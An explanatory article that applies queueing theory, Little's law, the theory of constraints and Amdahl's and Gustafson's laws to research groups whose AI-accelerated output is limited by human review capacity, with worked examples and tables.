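# Queueing and theory-of-constraints models of research limited by human review

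## A research pipeline described as a production line

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting lines. It relates the number of items waiting, the time they wait, and the speed of the people or machines that serve them. The theory of constraints is a management method that grew out of factory scheduling in the late 1970s. Its users look for the stage that limits the whole operation and concentrate their effort there. Both apply to research if we treat it as a production line in which someone chooses a question, a person or software generates a result, a colleague reviews it, and other people build on it and find new questions in it.

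Few people worry about review when results take far longer to produce than to check. AI systems that write code, run experiments and draft proofs narrow that gap, and Anthropic, which develops such systems, has said that code review became a bottleneck.

### Ten researchers and their hours

A hypothetical group of ten researchers works 400 hours a week, 40 hours each. A result takes 8 hours to produce and 2 hours to review, and the reviewer is never the person who produced it. If the group did nothing else and wasted no time, it could finish 40 results a week. Real groups keep some slack. This one spends 32 hours a week choosing questions and 288 producing results, and reserves the remaining 80 for review. It therefore produces 36 results a week. The terms used for production lines apply to this group as follows.

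| Term | Meaning | In the group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The human checking a result must pass before others rely on it | A colleague reads the result and accepts it or sends it back |
| Review depth | The reviewer time spent on one result | 2 hours |
| Arrival rate | The number of results reaching review per unit of time | 36 a week |
| Review capacity | The reviewer hours available per unit of time | 80 hours a week |
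| Utilisation | Reviewer hours demanded divided by reviewer hours available | 36 × 2 / 80 = 90% |
| Throughput | The number of results that finish the whole pipeline per unit of time | 36 a week |
| Work in progress | Results that someone has started but that have not finished review | 54, on an average day |
| Backlog | The part of the work in progress that is waiting for a reviewer | 9 of the 54 |
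| Lead time | The time from starting a result to finishing its review | 1.5 weeks |
| Bottleneck (or constraint) | The stage whose capacity limits the whole pipeline | Generation: all 288 hours are in use, while reviewers have 8 to spare |
| Escaped error | An error that review fails to catch | A wrong sign in a formula that the reviewer passes |
| Rework | Human work that an escaped error causes later | 20 hours spent repairing an analysis that used the formula |

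### Little's law

Nobody in the group has to time a single result to arrive at the lead time of 1.5 weeks. It follows from two other entries in the table, by an equation that John Little proved in 1961 while he was teaching at the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland:

work in progress = throughput × lead time

With 54 results in progress and 36 finishing each week, the average result takes 54 / 36 = 1.5 weeks. The equation also holds for any part of the line. Nine results wait for a reviewer and 36 a week pass through, so the average wait is a quarter of a week, or 10 working hours. In *Little's Law*, Little and Graves (2008) give an example similar to reviewing. A student receives 50 messages a day that need a reply and has 150 unanswered on average, so she takes an average of three days to answer. They write the law as L = λW and note that factory managers usually call the lead time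 "cycle time" or "flow time".

The proof uses a graph of the number of unfinished results against time, over a period that begins and ends with none. The area under the curve divided by the length of the period is the average work in progress. The same area divided by the number of results that passed through is the average time each one spent in the line. The first average therefore equals the second multiplied by the throughput, which is the number of results per unit of time. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains the relationship physically by noting that an item in a queue is also waiting, so the same minutes count towards both averages.

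The law depends on very little else. It holds regardless of how many reviewers there are, whether they take the oldest result first, how widely review times vary or whether results arrive evenly. Little and Graves give the example of a supermarket that is empty when it opens and when it closes. The law is exact for each day, even though shoppers arrive in bursts and stay for very different lengths of time.

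Most research groups never empty their pipeline, so before using Little's law they should check that, over the period of measurement, the amount of unfinished work stays roughly level, its average age does not drift, and nothing drops out unfinished. The condition about age is the easiest to overlook. Little and Graves imagine a shop that keeps 100 dolls in stock and sells two a week, which suggests that a doll spends 50 weeks on the shelf. But one replacement doll in ten wears a mauve hat, and customers hardly ever buy those. After five years about half the stock is mauve, and the dolls that do sell leave in well under 50 weeks while the rest keep getting older. If reviewers choose what they review, long and tedious proofs will probably accumulate in the queue in the same way. One remedy is to follow a fixed batch, such as every result started in March, until the last one has left, because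 the law is exact for such a batch.

Because Little's law is a theorem, no measurement can refute it, and it contains no advice. It implies that a group can finish more results per week only if it has more in progress or gets each one through sooner, but opening more drafts will not necessarily raise output. If the slowest stage is already busy all week, the extra drafts only lengthen the lead time.

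### The slowest stage sets the pace

Eliyahu Goldratt was a physicist whose neighbour ran a plant that made chicken coops. According to *The evolution of a management philosophy* (Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner, 2007), the neighbour asked him for help with scheduling, and Goldratt wrote a program that tripled the plant's output. In 1984, he and Jeff Cox presented the reasoning in a novel, *The Goal*, about Alex Rogo, the manager of a failing factory, whose old physics teacher Jonah keeps questioning him. On a hike with a troop of boys, Rogo notices that the slowest boy, Herbie, sets the pace for the whole troop. He then looks for the machines that limit the plant's output in the same way. Jonah tells him that a resource is a bottleneck if demand on it equals or exceeds its capacity. The plant has two bottlenecks, an automated machine tool and the furnaces for heat-treating steel.

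If the ten researchers get an AI tool that cuts the time to produce a result from 8 hours to 4, their 288 hours of generation yield 72 results a week instead of 36. Reviewing them all would take 144 hours, but the group has only 80, so utilisation is 180%. Throughput rises only from 36 to 40, the most that 80 hours of review can handle, and the backlog grows by 32 results a week. A tool that cuts production to 2 hours yields 144 results a week, but throughput is still 40. In *The Race* (1986), Goldratt and Robert Fox made this a rule, which Watson and colleagues reprint: "An hour saved at a non-bottleneck is just a mirage."

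The companion rule is that an hour lost at the bottleneck is an hour lost to the whole system. The plant's accountant prices an hour of the machine tool at $32.50, but Jonah divides the monthly cost of the entire plant, $1.6 million, by the 585 hours the machine can run, and gets $2,735. Dividing the research group's 400 paid hours by its 80 hours of review gives five, so once review is the bottleneck, each wasted reviewer hour costs the group five hours of salaries.

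The novel also shows how a faster tool can reduce capacity. On the novel's figures, the new machine tool makes 6 parts an hour, while the plant's older machines, two, five and three of three different types, could together make about 37. Everyone in the plant thinks of the new machine as efficient because it does in 10 minutes a job that took 14 minutes on the older ones. Weekly output depends on the number of machines or reviewers as well as the time each takes per item, so a reviewer who works twice as fast does not replace five who have left.

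The rule about saved hours assumes that an hour stays where it was saved, which need not be true in research. A milling machine cannot heat-treat steel, but a researcher who finishes early can review a colleague's work. If the group reserves only the 32 hours for choosing questions and moves the remaining 368 freely between production and review, a result that takes 4 hours to produce and 2 to review uses 6 of those hours, and throughput can reach about 61 results a week. An hour saved in production can then raise throughput. How well this works depends on whether people can do each other's jobs. Little reports a warning from Mark Harris, a doctor who designs staffing schedules for hospital emergency departments. When there are too few nurses, patients wait for them while extra doctors stand idle, and doctors who help with nursing work can cause confusion and make matters worse.

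Goldratt's general procedure has five steps, known as the five focusing steps:

1. **Identify** the constraint: find the stage that limits the output of the whole.
2. **Exploit** it: get as much as possible out of that stage with the resources already there.
3. **Subordinate** everything else: run the other stages at the pace the constraint can absorb, even if that leaves them idle at times.
4. **Elevate** the constraint: add capacity at that stage, which usually costs money.
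5. **Repeat**: when another stage has become the constraint, start again, and do not let old habits become a constraint in their turn.

According to *The Process Of Change*, a page on the practitioner's website A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints, the list was only implicit in the earliest versions of the novel and became explicit in later editions and in other texts from 1990. The warning in the last step has a basis in the plot. Rogo's plant improves until it lacks customers rather than machine hours, but for some time his staff keep releasing material to suit the two old bottlenecks, and unordered goods pile up. A constraint can therefore be something other than a machine or a person. Watson and colleagues also count weak demand and company rules, so a rule that every result needs two reviewers would qualify.

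A novel is not evidence that the theory works, and the theory's record in real factories is mixed. Watson and colleagues, who are sympathetic to it, cite academic tests in which plants using the theory produced more, with less stock and shorter lead times, than plants using rival methods. They also cite a 2003 survey in which under 5% of American factories based their improvement work on it. Balakrishnan, Cheng and Trietsch (2008), in *The Theory of Constraints in Academia*, describe a continuing debate about how much of the theory is new and how effective it has been. The arithmetic of the bottleneck does not depend on that debate. Whether managers do better with the five steps than with another scheme is an empirical question, and results from factories are weak evidence about research groups.

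### Where review is unlike a machine

In Rogo's plant, inspection is a small job that can happen almost anywhere along the line. Jonah has Rogo move it to just before the bottleneck, so that the bottleneck works only on good parts. In the research pipeline, inspection is itself the bottleneck, and it behaves differently from a machine like the plant's furnace.

The speed of review depends on how thoroughly people do it. Suppose the group with the 4-hour tool quietly cuts review from 2 hours per result to 1. Reviewing 72 results now takes 72 of the 80 available hours. Utilisation is back at 90%, the backlog stops growing, and throughput is double the original 36. The problem has gone from all the figures a manager would normally check. But more errors have probably escaped review, and by definition nobody has noticed them yet. They show up later as rework, and an error that takes 20 hours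 to repair uses as much time as 20 of the shortened reviews.

Review also produces a judgement. A gauge gives the same reading twice on the same steel part, but two reviewers of one proof may disagree, and either can pass a faulty result or reject a sound one. Throughput is the number of results that pass review. People who want to build on those results care how many are right, and the two numbers can move in opposite directions.

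Rejected results add to the reviewers' work because authors revise them and send them back. In the novel, by contrast, the plant scraps the roughly one hundred parts that inspectors reject, so it loses the machine time but does no more work on them. If reviewers return one submission in ten, and each revised version needs a full review with the same chance of failing, the average result takes 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 reviews. For the original group, with its 36 results a week, this raises the demand on reviewers from 72 hours to 80 and uses up their slack. Revising also takes time that authors would otherwise spend generating results.

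The group of ten is simpler than any real one in three respects:

- Its results are identical. In practice one is a five-line fix and the next a proof of 200 pages.
- Every review takes exactly 2 hours, however many others are waiting and however late it is on a Friday.
- Review capacity stays at 80 hours a week. Real reviewers leave, train up or lose interest, and a long queue can itself eat into their time.

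Little gives a measured example of that last effect from computing. In a benchmark test of a server, response times rose gradually as the load grew, then sharply at around 18 requests a second. He attributes the sharp rise to the server spending more and more of its effort tracking requests it had not yet answered.

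## Queueing models: how waits and backlogs grow

Little's server slowed down partly because it spent effort on tracking its own queue. Waits also rise steeply near full load when the queue costs the reviewer no effort at all. Consider one person who reviews for 40 hours a week. Results arrive at random, so a new one is equally likely at any moment, no matter how long ago the last one came. Mathematicians call this a Poisson process. Reviews take 2 hours on average, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution: about 63% are shorter than the average, and one in twenty lasts more than 6 hours. If ρ stands for utilisation, the average wait before a review begins is

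average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × 2 hours

| Results arriving per week | Utilisation | Average wait | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 hours | 0.5 |
| 16 | 80% | 8 hours | 3.2 |
| 18 | 90% | 18 hours | 8.1 |
| 19 | 95% | 38 hours | 18 |

An extra result each week adds more to the average wait when the reviewer is already busy. Going from 10 results a week to 11 adds 27 minutes, while going from 18 to 19 adds 20 hours.

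At 90% utilisation the reviewer has 4 free hours a week, yet the average result waits 18 hours because the reviewer cannot save free time for busy periods. An idle hour on Tuesday does not help when five results arrive together on Thursday. If results arrived exactly every 2.5 hours and each took exactly 2 hours to review, none would wait. Queues form because arrivals and review times are irregular, and they take longer to clear when utilisation is high. At 50% the reviewer has 20 hours a week to catch up after a busy day, and at 95% only 2.

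### Congestion, variability and review time

Exponential review times are a convenient special case. Felix Pollaczek published a formula in 1930 that works for any distribution of review times, and Aleksandr Khinchine gave it a probabilistic form two years later:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + cₛ²) / 2 × average review time

The first factor measures congestion. It is 1 at 50% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The middle factor measures variability and depends on cₛ², the squared coefficient of variation of the review times, which is their variance divided by the square of their average. cₛ² is 0 if all reviews take equally long and 1 if review times are exponentially distributed, in which case the middle factor is also 1.

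The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula follows from Little's law. A new result has to wait for the review already under way to finish and for the results ahead of it to be reviewed. By Little's law, the average number of results ahead of it is the arrival rate times the average wait. Multiplying that number by the average review time gives the time needed to review them, which is ρ times the average wait. The average wait therefore equals ρ times itself plus the average time left on the current review, so it is that time left divided by 1 − ρ. The reviewer is busy with probability ρ, in which case the current review has on average (1 + cₛ²) / 2 times the average review time left. This is more than half the average review time when review times vary, because a result is more likely to arrive during a long review than during a short one. If half the reviews take 1 hour and half take 3, the 3-hour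 reviews fill three quarters of the reviewer's busy time, and the average time left is 1.25 hours, compared with 1 hour if every review took 2.

Variation in review time greatly lengthens waits when a five-line fix and a 200-page proof share a queue. Suppose 19 results in 20 take an hour to review and the twentieth takes 21 hours. The average review time is 2 hours and cₛ² is 4.75. At 90% utilisation, the average wait is 52 hours, compared with 18 if review times with the same average were exponentially distributed and 9 if they were all identical.

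Review time appears twice in the formula, as the last factor and inside ρ. If the reviewer at 90% utilisation cuts the average review from 2 hours to 1, and review times remain exponentially distributed, utilisation falls to 45% and the wait drops from 18 hours to 49 minutes. A reviewer can't shorten the queue as much by any other change, so shallow review is tempting.

In 1961 John Kingman extended the formula to arrivals that are more or less regular than a Poisson process:

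average wait ≈ ρ / (1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²) / 2 × average review time

Here cₐ² is the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals. It is 0 for evenly spaced arrivals, 1 for random ones and higher for arrivals that come in bursts. If cₐ² is 3 and review times are exponentially distributed, the waits in the table double. Kingman's formula is an approximation that becomes exact only as utilisation nears 100%, but engineers also rely on it at moderate loads.

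Some results wait much longer than the average of 38 hours. Kingman (1962) proved in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic* that waits roughly follow an exponential distribution when utilisation is close to 100%. At 95% utilisation, about one result in twenty therefore waits more than three times the average, or nearly three working weeks. These are long-run figures, and a nearly saturated queue that starts empty can take many months to reach them, so a group whose load has just jumped will at first see shorter waits than the formula gives.

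### When more arrives than reviewers can handle

At 100% utilisation the formulas divide by zero. Above 100%, the backlog keeps growing, so there is no long-run average, and subtraction describes the growth better than probability theory does. If 60 results arrive each week and the group of ten can review 40, the backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 520 after half a year. A result that joins the queue then and takes its turn waits about 13 weeks, the time needed to review the 520 ahead of it.

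The backlog remains even after review capacity matches arrivals. If the group raises its capacity to 60 results a week after half a year, the backlog stays at 520 results and every new result waits nearly 9 weeks. If it instead keeps the old capacity and cuts arrivals to 30 a week, the backlog shrinks by 10 a week and takes another year to clear.

Simulations track this with one line of arithmetic per period:

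new backlog = the larger of 0 and (old backlog + arrivals − reviews the group has time for)

The backlog can't fall below zero because nobody can review next week's results during a slow week. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses this rule for a team in which AI agents pass some problems up to people. The number of new problems is random, and its average rises with the amount of work the agents complete and with the team's technical debt, the shortcuts in old code that make later changes harder. As debt accumulates, the load on people can therefore grow even while the agents' output stays level.

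Some institutions do not let results wait. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models a venue that decides on everything it receives and checks what it can. The model divides the checking that claims require by the checking the community can do, which gives a ratio equivalent to utilisation. When the ratio exceeds 1, the share of claims verified is 1 divided by the ratio. With 60 arrivals a week and capacity for 40, reviewers check two thirds of the results, and the venue decides on the other 20 without checking them. An overload that causes a 13-week wait at one institution can therefore cause a steady flow of unverified results at another.

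### The date at which load overtakes capacity

Most groups will not jump from 36 results a week to 60 overnight. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, models a gradual approach to overload at institutions such as patent offices and journals, where anyone may submit. Thorough review is possible only while

number of submissions × reviewer time per submission ≤ review capacity

The two quantities on the left may both grow, and their growth compounds. If submissions rise by 20% a year and each needs 10% more reviewer time, the load rises by 32%. Naito assumes that capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, as it might through steady hiring. Let g be the annual growth rate of the load, s the starting capacity divided by the starting load, and a the yearly addition to capacity as a fraction of its starting level. Load overtakes capacity after t years, where

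(1 + g)ᵗ = s × (1 + a × t)

With no growth in capacity, the solution is t = ln s / ln(1 + g). An institution that starts at 50% utilisation and faces 30% annual growth reaches full utilisation in ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 2.6 years. The publisher Springer Nature reported growth of about this size in 2025, when its submissions rose by more than 30%, to 3.1 million (cited in *The Verification Bottleneck*, 2026). The next table applies Naito's equations to the same institution under different policies.

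| Policy, starting from 50% utilisation and 30% growth in load | Years until overload |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.6 |
| Add 10% of the starting capacity every year | 3.9 |
| Halve the growth of the load to 15% | 5.0 |
| Double capacity at once | 5.3 |
| Increase capacity by 20% a year, compounded | 8.7 |
| Increase capacity by 30% a year, compounded | Never |

At this growth rate, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, and doubling it again adds another 2.6. Naito calculates that even a permanent 95% cut in the load would postpone overload by only 11.4 years. Compound growth eventually cancels out any single improvement, however large. An institution avoids overload for good only if its capacity keeps growing by at least the same percentage each year as its load, so it has to slow the growth of the load, speed up the growth of capacity, or both.

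Waits are already long by the overload date in the table. The institution with no change in policy reaches 90% utilisation after about 2.2 years, five months before overload. A manager who watches only whether load exceeds capacity will have little warning, because the wait rises slowly for the first year and then quickly.

Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and its weakest part is the growth in reviewer time per submission. He suggests that readers who cannot tell where a text comes from need longer to decide how to judge it, but says that nobody has measured this effect. In a simulation of 100,000 sets of assumed values, the median year of overload is year five if institutions only expand review. The simulated institutions start at 10% to 50% utilisation, submissions grow by 10% to 27% a year, and time per submission grows by 10% to 40%. These results depend on the chosen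 ranges and do not forecast when any real institution will fail. For compound growth to outrun steady hiring, the total load only has to keep growing at a constant percentage rate.

### Fast drafts with occasional expensive repairs

Load and capacity are averages, and an AI tool can lower the average human time per task while making the queue longer. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) works out when this happens. In its model, tasks arrive at random at a team that either does each one by hand or lets an AI system draft it. Drafting with AI takes no human time, but someone has to review each draft, and the same team has to repair the damage when an error occasionally gets past review.

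In the main example, a manual task takes 1 hour on average, with a squared coefficient of variation of 0.10 (a standard deviation of about 19 minutes). Reviewing an AI draft always takes half an hour, but in 15% of cases an error escapes and causes rework averaging about 2 hours 20 minutes. The AI route therefore averages 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours, 15% less than manual work. But its times vary more, with a squared coefficient of variation of 1.25, because most tasks take 30 minutes and a few take several hours.

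The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait from these numbers. At an arrival rate of 0.5 tasks an hour, utilisation on the manual route is 50% and the average wait is 0.5 / 0.5 × 1.10 / 2 × 1 = 0.55 hours. Utilisation on the AI route is lower, at 42.5%, but the average wait is longer, at 0.425 / 0.575 × 2.25 / 2 × 0.85 = 0.71 hours.

| Tasks arriving per hour | Manual: utilisation | Manual: average wait | AI route: utilisation | AI route: average wait |
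|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 33 minutes | 42.5% | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 76% | 1 hour 45 minutes | 65% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.9 | 90% | 4 hours 57 minutes | 76.5% | 3 hours 7 minutes |

At the lower rate, a rare long repair holds up everyone behind it, and the time saved on ordinary tasks does not make up for that. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the saving brings utilisation down from 90% to 76.5%, which cuts the congestion factor from 9 to about 3.3 and outweighs the extra variability. The two curves cross at an arrival rate of about 0.76. Bartolucci and Vivo express the trade-off as a condition. The AI route has the shorter wait if

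(1 + cₛ² for AI) / (1 + cₛ² for manual) < (manual time / AI time)² × (spare capacity with AI / spare capacity with manual work)

where the times are averages and spare capacity is 1 minus utilisation. In the example the left side is 2.05. The right side is 1.59 at 0.5 tasks an hour and 3.25 at 0.9.

They call the gap between shorter tasks and longer waits the "variance wedge". In their example, it makes little difference to when a task is finished. The waits in the table end when work on a task begins. With the human time for the task included, the AI route takes 1.557 hours from start to finish at the lower arrival rate, compared with 1.550 for manual work. The AI route is never slower by much more than a minute, and it is faster at low and high arrival rates.

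The model also assumes that the team does any rework in the same sitting as the review. In practice, errors are usually found days or weeks after review, and each repair joins the queue as a separate job. Splitting one long job into two shorter ones makes job lengths vary less. If repairs return at random times and everything else in the example stays the same, the two routes have the same average wait per visit to the queue at about 0.52 tasks an hour instead of 0.76.

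*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a more detailed simulation, in which eight software developers submit changes that reviewers handle in order of arrival. When AI-generated code raised the number of changes, lead time fell by 13% where reviewers had spare capacity, but rose elsewhere, and rose sharply once review was saturated. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, by contrast, AI helps most when the team is busy. The results differ because Bartolucci and Vivo hold the arrival rate fixed, while Alenezi's developers start a new change as soon as they finish the last one, so faster writing sends more work to review. Alenezi's assumption is more realistic for research groups that use AI to produce more results, though his findings also come from a simulation and not from observations of real teams.

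### When AI can rescue an overloaded queue

If more manual work arrives than people can do, the question is whether the AI route can bring the load below capacity. Variability does not matter for this, only averages. Bartolucci and Vivo give two conditions. The AI route must take less human time than manual work:

review time + probability of an escaped error × average rework < manual time

Enough tasks must also take that route. If λ is the arrival rate and the team supplies one hour of work per hour, the share of tasks on the AI route must exceed

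(λ × manual time − 1) / (λ × (manual time − AI time))

Suppose 1.1 tasks an hour arrive at the team in the example. Manual work alone would put utilisation at 110%, and the backlog would grow without limit. The formula gives 0.1 / (1.1 × 0.15) = 61% as the minimum share of tasks that must go through the AI system. Just above that share, the team is still almost fully loaded and waits are very long. The average wait is 26 hours when 80% of tasks go through the AI system, and about 14 hours when all of them do. Although the AI system's drafting takes no human time, it raises the team's capacity by only 18%, so above 1.18 tasks an hour the backlog grows even if every task goes through the system.

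A small rise in the error rate can remove even that gain. If each escaped error takes 2 hours 20 minutes to rework, the AI route takes more human time than manual work once more than 21% of drafts contain an escaped error. The authors assume 15%. Shorter reviews do not necessarily help, because the authors also assume that reviewers are more likely to miss an error when they spend less time on a draft. The authors keep review time fixed in these calculations, although elsewhere they let reviewers skip drafts that look safe when the queue is long.

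The first condition is also easy to misjudge from a company's own records. If customers, auditors or another team deal with the escaped errors, the team that uses the AI system never logs the rework, and its queue appears stable because others are doing part of its work. A research group misses rework in the same way when others build on its results and discover the errors.

### Pooled reviewers, bursts and unmeasured numbers

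Most of these formulas treat all reviewers as one. Several reviewers who share a queue do much better at the same utilisation, because a long review occupies only one of them. The Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that an arrival finds every reviewer busy, shows how much better. With random arrivals and exponential reviews averaging 2 hours, the average waits are:

| Utilisation | One reviewer | Ten reviewers sharing a queue |
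|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 95% | 38 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 99% | 198 hours | 19 hours |

With more reviewers, waits still rise steeply, but only at higher utilisation. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) finds the same pattern for 6, 10 and 15 doctors, with more staff reducing delays at any given utilisation but not removing the steep rise near saturation. The ten-person group has the equivalent of two full-time reviewers. For two reviewers at 90% utilisation, the formula gives a wait of 8.5 hours, fairly close to the 10 hours in the group's table.

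Sharing a queue works only if every reviewer can review every result. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes a uniform pool of experts, and notes that its results extend to experts with nested skills, where a more senior person can do everything a junior one can. Specialists in different fields do not fit that pattern. If ten specialists each receive only their own field's results, there are ten separate queues, and at 90% utilisation each result waits 18 hours instead of the 1.3 hours it would wait in a shared queue. Only people who can follow a specialised proof can review it, and a department of fifty may have two. Bartolucci and Vivo similarly define capacity as the time of the scarce reviewing layer, not the hours of the whole staff.

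Random arrivals are another optimistic assumption. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) reports that submissions to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* tripled in a year. The journal's editors say that many people sent in "four to six papers within one or two weeks". Such bundles lengthen waits even if the yearly total stays the same. For the single reviewer at 90% utilisation, the average wait is 58 hours if results arrive in bundles of five at random times, compared with 18 hours if they arrive one by one. AI agents that finish a batch of experiments overnight would have a similar effect.

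Arrivals may also depend on the queue. If a fixed number of AI agents each waited for a review before starting new work, they would submit work more slowly when reviewers fell behind. People who give up waiting can add to the load if they try again. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) studies telephone queues for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. The standard staffing formula assumes that callers who hang up do not call back, but many do. Its recommended staffing levels are up to 84% lower than those from a model that includes repeat calls. Similarly, authors who withdraw a slow submission and send it to another journal can add to the load on reviewers who serve both journals.

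The crossing at 0.76 depends on numbers that Bartolucci and Vivo chose as an illustration. If the squared coefficient of variation for the AI route were below 0.52 instead of 1.25, AI would shorten waits at every arrival rate. If it were 3, the crossing would move up to 0.92. The coefficient for manual work matters just as much, and 0.10 is low for research, where an analysis expected to take an hour can take a day. At 0.5, which Bartolucci and Vivo use elsewhere in the paper, the crossing falls to 0.36. At 1, there is no crossing because AI shortens waits at every arrival rate. The conditions for rescuing an overloaded queue are more robust because they contain only averages.

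*The Verification Bottleneck* cites a survey in which 46% of scientists who said AI saved them time reported spending more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output. This figure does not cover the rare, time-consuming repairs that determine the variability, which Bartolucci and Vivo consider the hardest of their quantities to estimate. Measuring it would require following each result for months after review, recording every hour anyone spent repairing it, and collecting enough cases to include the worst ones.

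## How much faster the whole can go when only generation speeds up

Queueing formulas give the wait at a given load, but a group that adopts a faster tool also wants to know how many more results it can finish. Suppose the ten researchers spend all of their 400 hours a week producing and reviewing. At 8 hours of production and 2 of review per result, they finish 40 results a week. An AI system then makes production 50 times faster, so a result takes about 10 minutes to produce but still 2 hours to review. The human time per result falls from 10 hours to 2.16, so they can finish 185 results a week, 4.6 times as many as before. If production took no time, they could finish 200, or 5 times the original number.

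### Amdahl's law

The general rule bears the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Let s be the share of the original time that goes to the part that does not get faster, and k the speedup of everything else. A job that used to take 1 unit of time now takes s + (1 − s) / k, so

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

The speedup stays below 1 / s however large k becomes. Review takes 2 of the original 10 hours, so s is 0.2 and the limit is 5.

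The law comes from a paper with no equations, in which Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers out of many processors that work in parallel. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs did what he called data management housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. He thought that a specialised machine might halve this share but was unlikely to cut it to a third, and concluded that throughput could rise at most five to seven times. Halving 40% leaves 20%, the same share as review in the group of ten, so the ceiling is also 5.

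The maximum speedup depends on how people divided their time before the tool arrived. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in chip design, gives an example in which generation takes 20% of the time. Making generation 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.235, and even infinitely fast generation would give only 1.25. A group that wants to predict its own gain therefore needs records of how it spent its time before it adopted AI.

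Review may also slow down. As *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out, a short AI answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a version of Amdahl's law in which every stage has its own speedup:

speedup = 1 / (w₁ / k₁ + w₂ / k₂ + …)

Each w is a stage's share of the original time, and k is below 1 for a stage that slows down. If review takes 3 hours instead of 2, its k is 2/3. With generation 50 times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.8 / 50 + 0.2 / (2/3)) = 3.2, compared with 4.6 if review still took 2 hours.

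### Who does the reviewing

To get 4.6 times the output, the researchers have to spend 370 hours a week on review instead of 80, because review now takes up 2 of every 2.16 hours of work. At the ceiling of 5 times the output, all ten people review full-time.

Suppose that eight of the ten only produce and two only review. Before the tool, the producers' 320 hours yield 40 results a week, and the reviewers' 80 hours are just enough to check them. With the tool, the producers could turn out 2,000 results a week, but throughput is still 40 because the reviewers can't check any more. If review time rises from 2 to 3 hours per result, the reviewers finish only about 27 a week, two thirds of the original number.

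| Speedup of generation | Anyone can review, 2 hours each | Anyone can review, 3 hours each | Two dedicated reviewers, 2 hours each | Two dedicated reviewers, 3 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 a week | 36 | 40 | 27 |
| 4 times | 100 | 80 | 40 | 27 |
| 10 times | 143 | 105 | 40 | 27 |
| 50 times | 185 | 127 | 40 | 27 |
| Generation takes no time | 200 | 133 | 40 | 27 |

With shared staff, the tool is worth having even if it makes review much slower. Throughput would fall back to 40 results a week only if review took almost 10 hours per result. With dedicated reviewers who are already busy all week, any increase in review time lowers throughput.

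Amdahl thought his limit of five to seven times would hold even if a separate processor did the housekeeping. This is consistent with the dedicated reviewers' speedup of 1, because his figures imply a second processor about as fast as the original machine. The equivalent would be ten dedicated reviewers, and the group has only two. If generation is fast enough, the speedup is the share of the group's hours that can go to review, divided by the 20% that review took originally. If five of the ten researchers can review, their 200 hours cover 100 results a week, and the speedup is 2.5.

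### Lead time and throughput

Amdahl's formula compares the time one job takes before and after a change, but people often read it as a gain in output. With shared staff, the speedup and the gain in output are equal because the group spends every hour it saves on another result. With dedicated reviewers, a result takes 2.16 hours instead of 10 if a reviewer is free, which is 4.6 times as fast, but the group still finishes 40 results a week.

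In the group as first described, with its 36 results a week, the average lead time of 60 working hours includes 48 in production. Only 8 of those are work on the result, and for the other 40 the draft lies untouched while its author does something else. What a 50-fold speedup does to this group depends on how people use it:

- **The whole production stage shrinks, and the group still sends 36 results a week to review.** Production takes about 1 hour and lead time falls to 13 hours. Throughput stays at 36.
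- **The tool shortens only the 8 hours of work, and the group still sends 36.** Drafts lie untouched for as long as before, and lead time falls only to 52 hours.
- **Everyone produces as much as the tool allows.** In the first week, 1,800 results reach review. Throughput rises from 36 to 40, and by the end of that week the last result in the queue faces a wait of 44 weeks.

*Between Spark and Silicon* adds that elapsed time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. If a group reviews only on Fridays, a draft that is ready on Tuesday instead of Thursday is reviewed no sooner. Overlapping steps, such as having a reviewer read an experiment's code while the experiment runs, can shorten the path even if the total work stays the same.

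### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's formula gives the speedup for a job of fixed size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that outside academic studies, people rarely use a faster computer to finish the same job sooner. They give it a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, and let it run for about as long as before. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had run three physics simulations on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, so Amdahl's formula would give speedups of about 110 to 200. They reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021, because they had enlarged the problems along with the number of processors, while the sequential part, such as loading the program, had hardly grown.

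Gustafson's formula therefore holds the running time constant and measures how much more work fits into it. If N is the number of processors and s′ is the sequential part's share of the time on the new machine, then

scaled speedup = N + (1 − N) × s′

For the group of ten, N is 50, the speedup of generation. If the researchers still spend 8 hours producing each result and 2 reviewing it, s′ is 0.2 and the scaled speedup is 50 − 49 × 0.2 = 40.2. The group would still finish 40 results a week, but each would previously have taken 400 hours to produce.

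The figure of 40.2 assumes that a reviewer can check a result 50 times as large in the same 2 hours. This is realistic if a huge computer search ends in a single counterexample that anyone can verify with a short calculation. But if the larger result consists of 50 experiments that each need 2 hours of checking, review takes 100 hours. Work that used to take 500 hours now takes 108, so the speedup is 4.6 again. Whether Amdahl's figure or Gustafson's is closer therefore depends on how review time grows with the size of a result.

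*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) assumes that human review grows in proportion to output, except where tests or formal proofs let a machine do the checking. Liang draws on Gustafson to make the narrower point that AI agents let people take on more routine problems in the same time, without speeding up work at the frontier.

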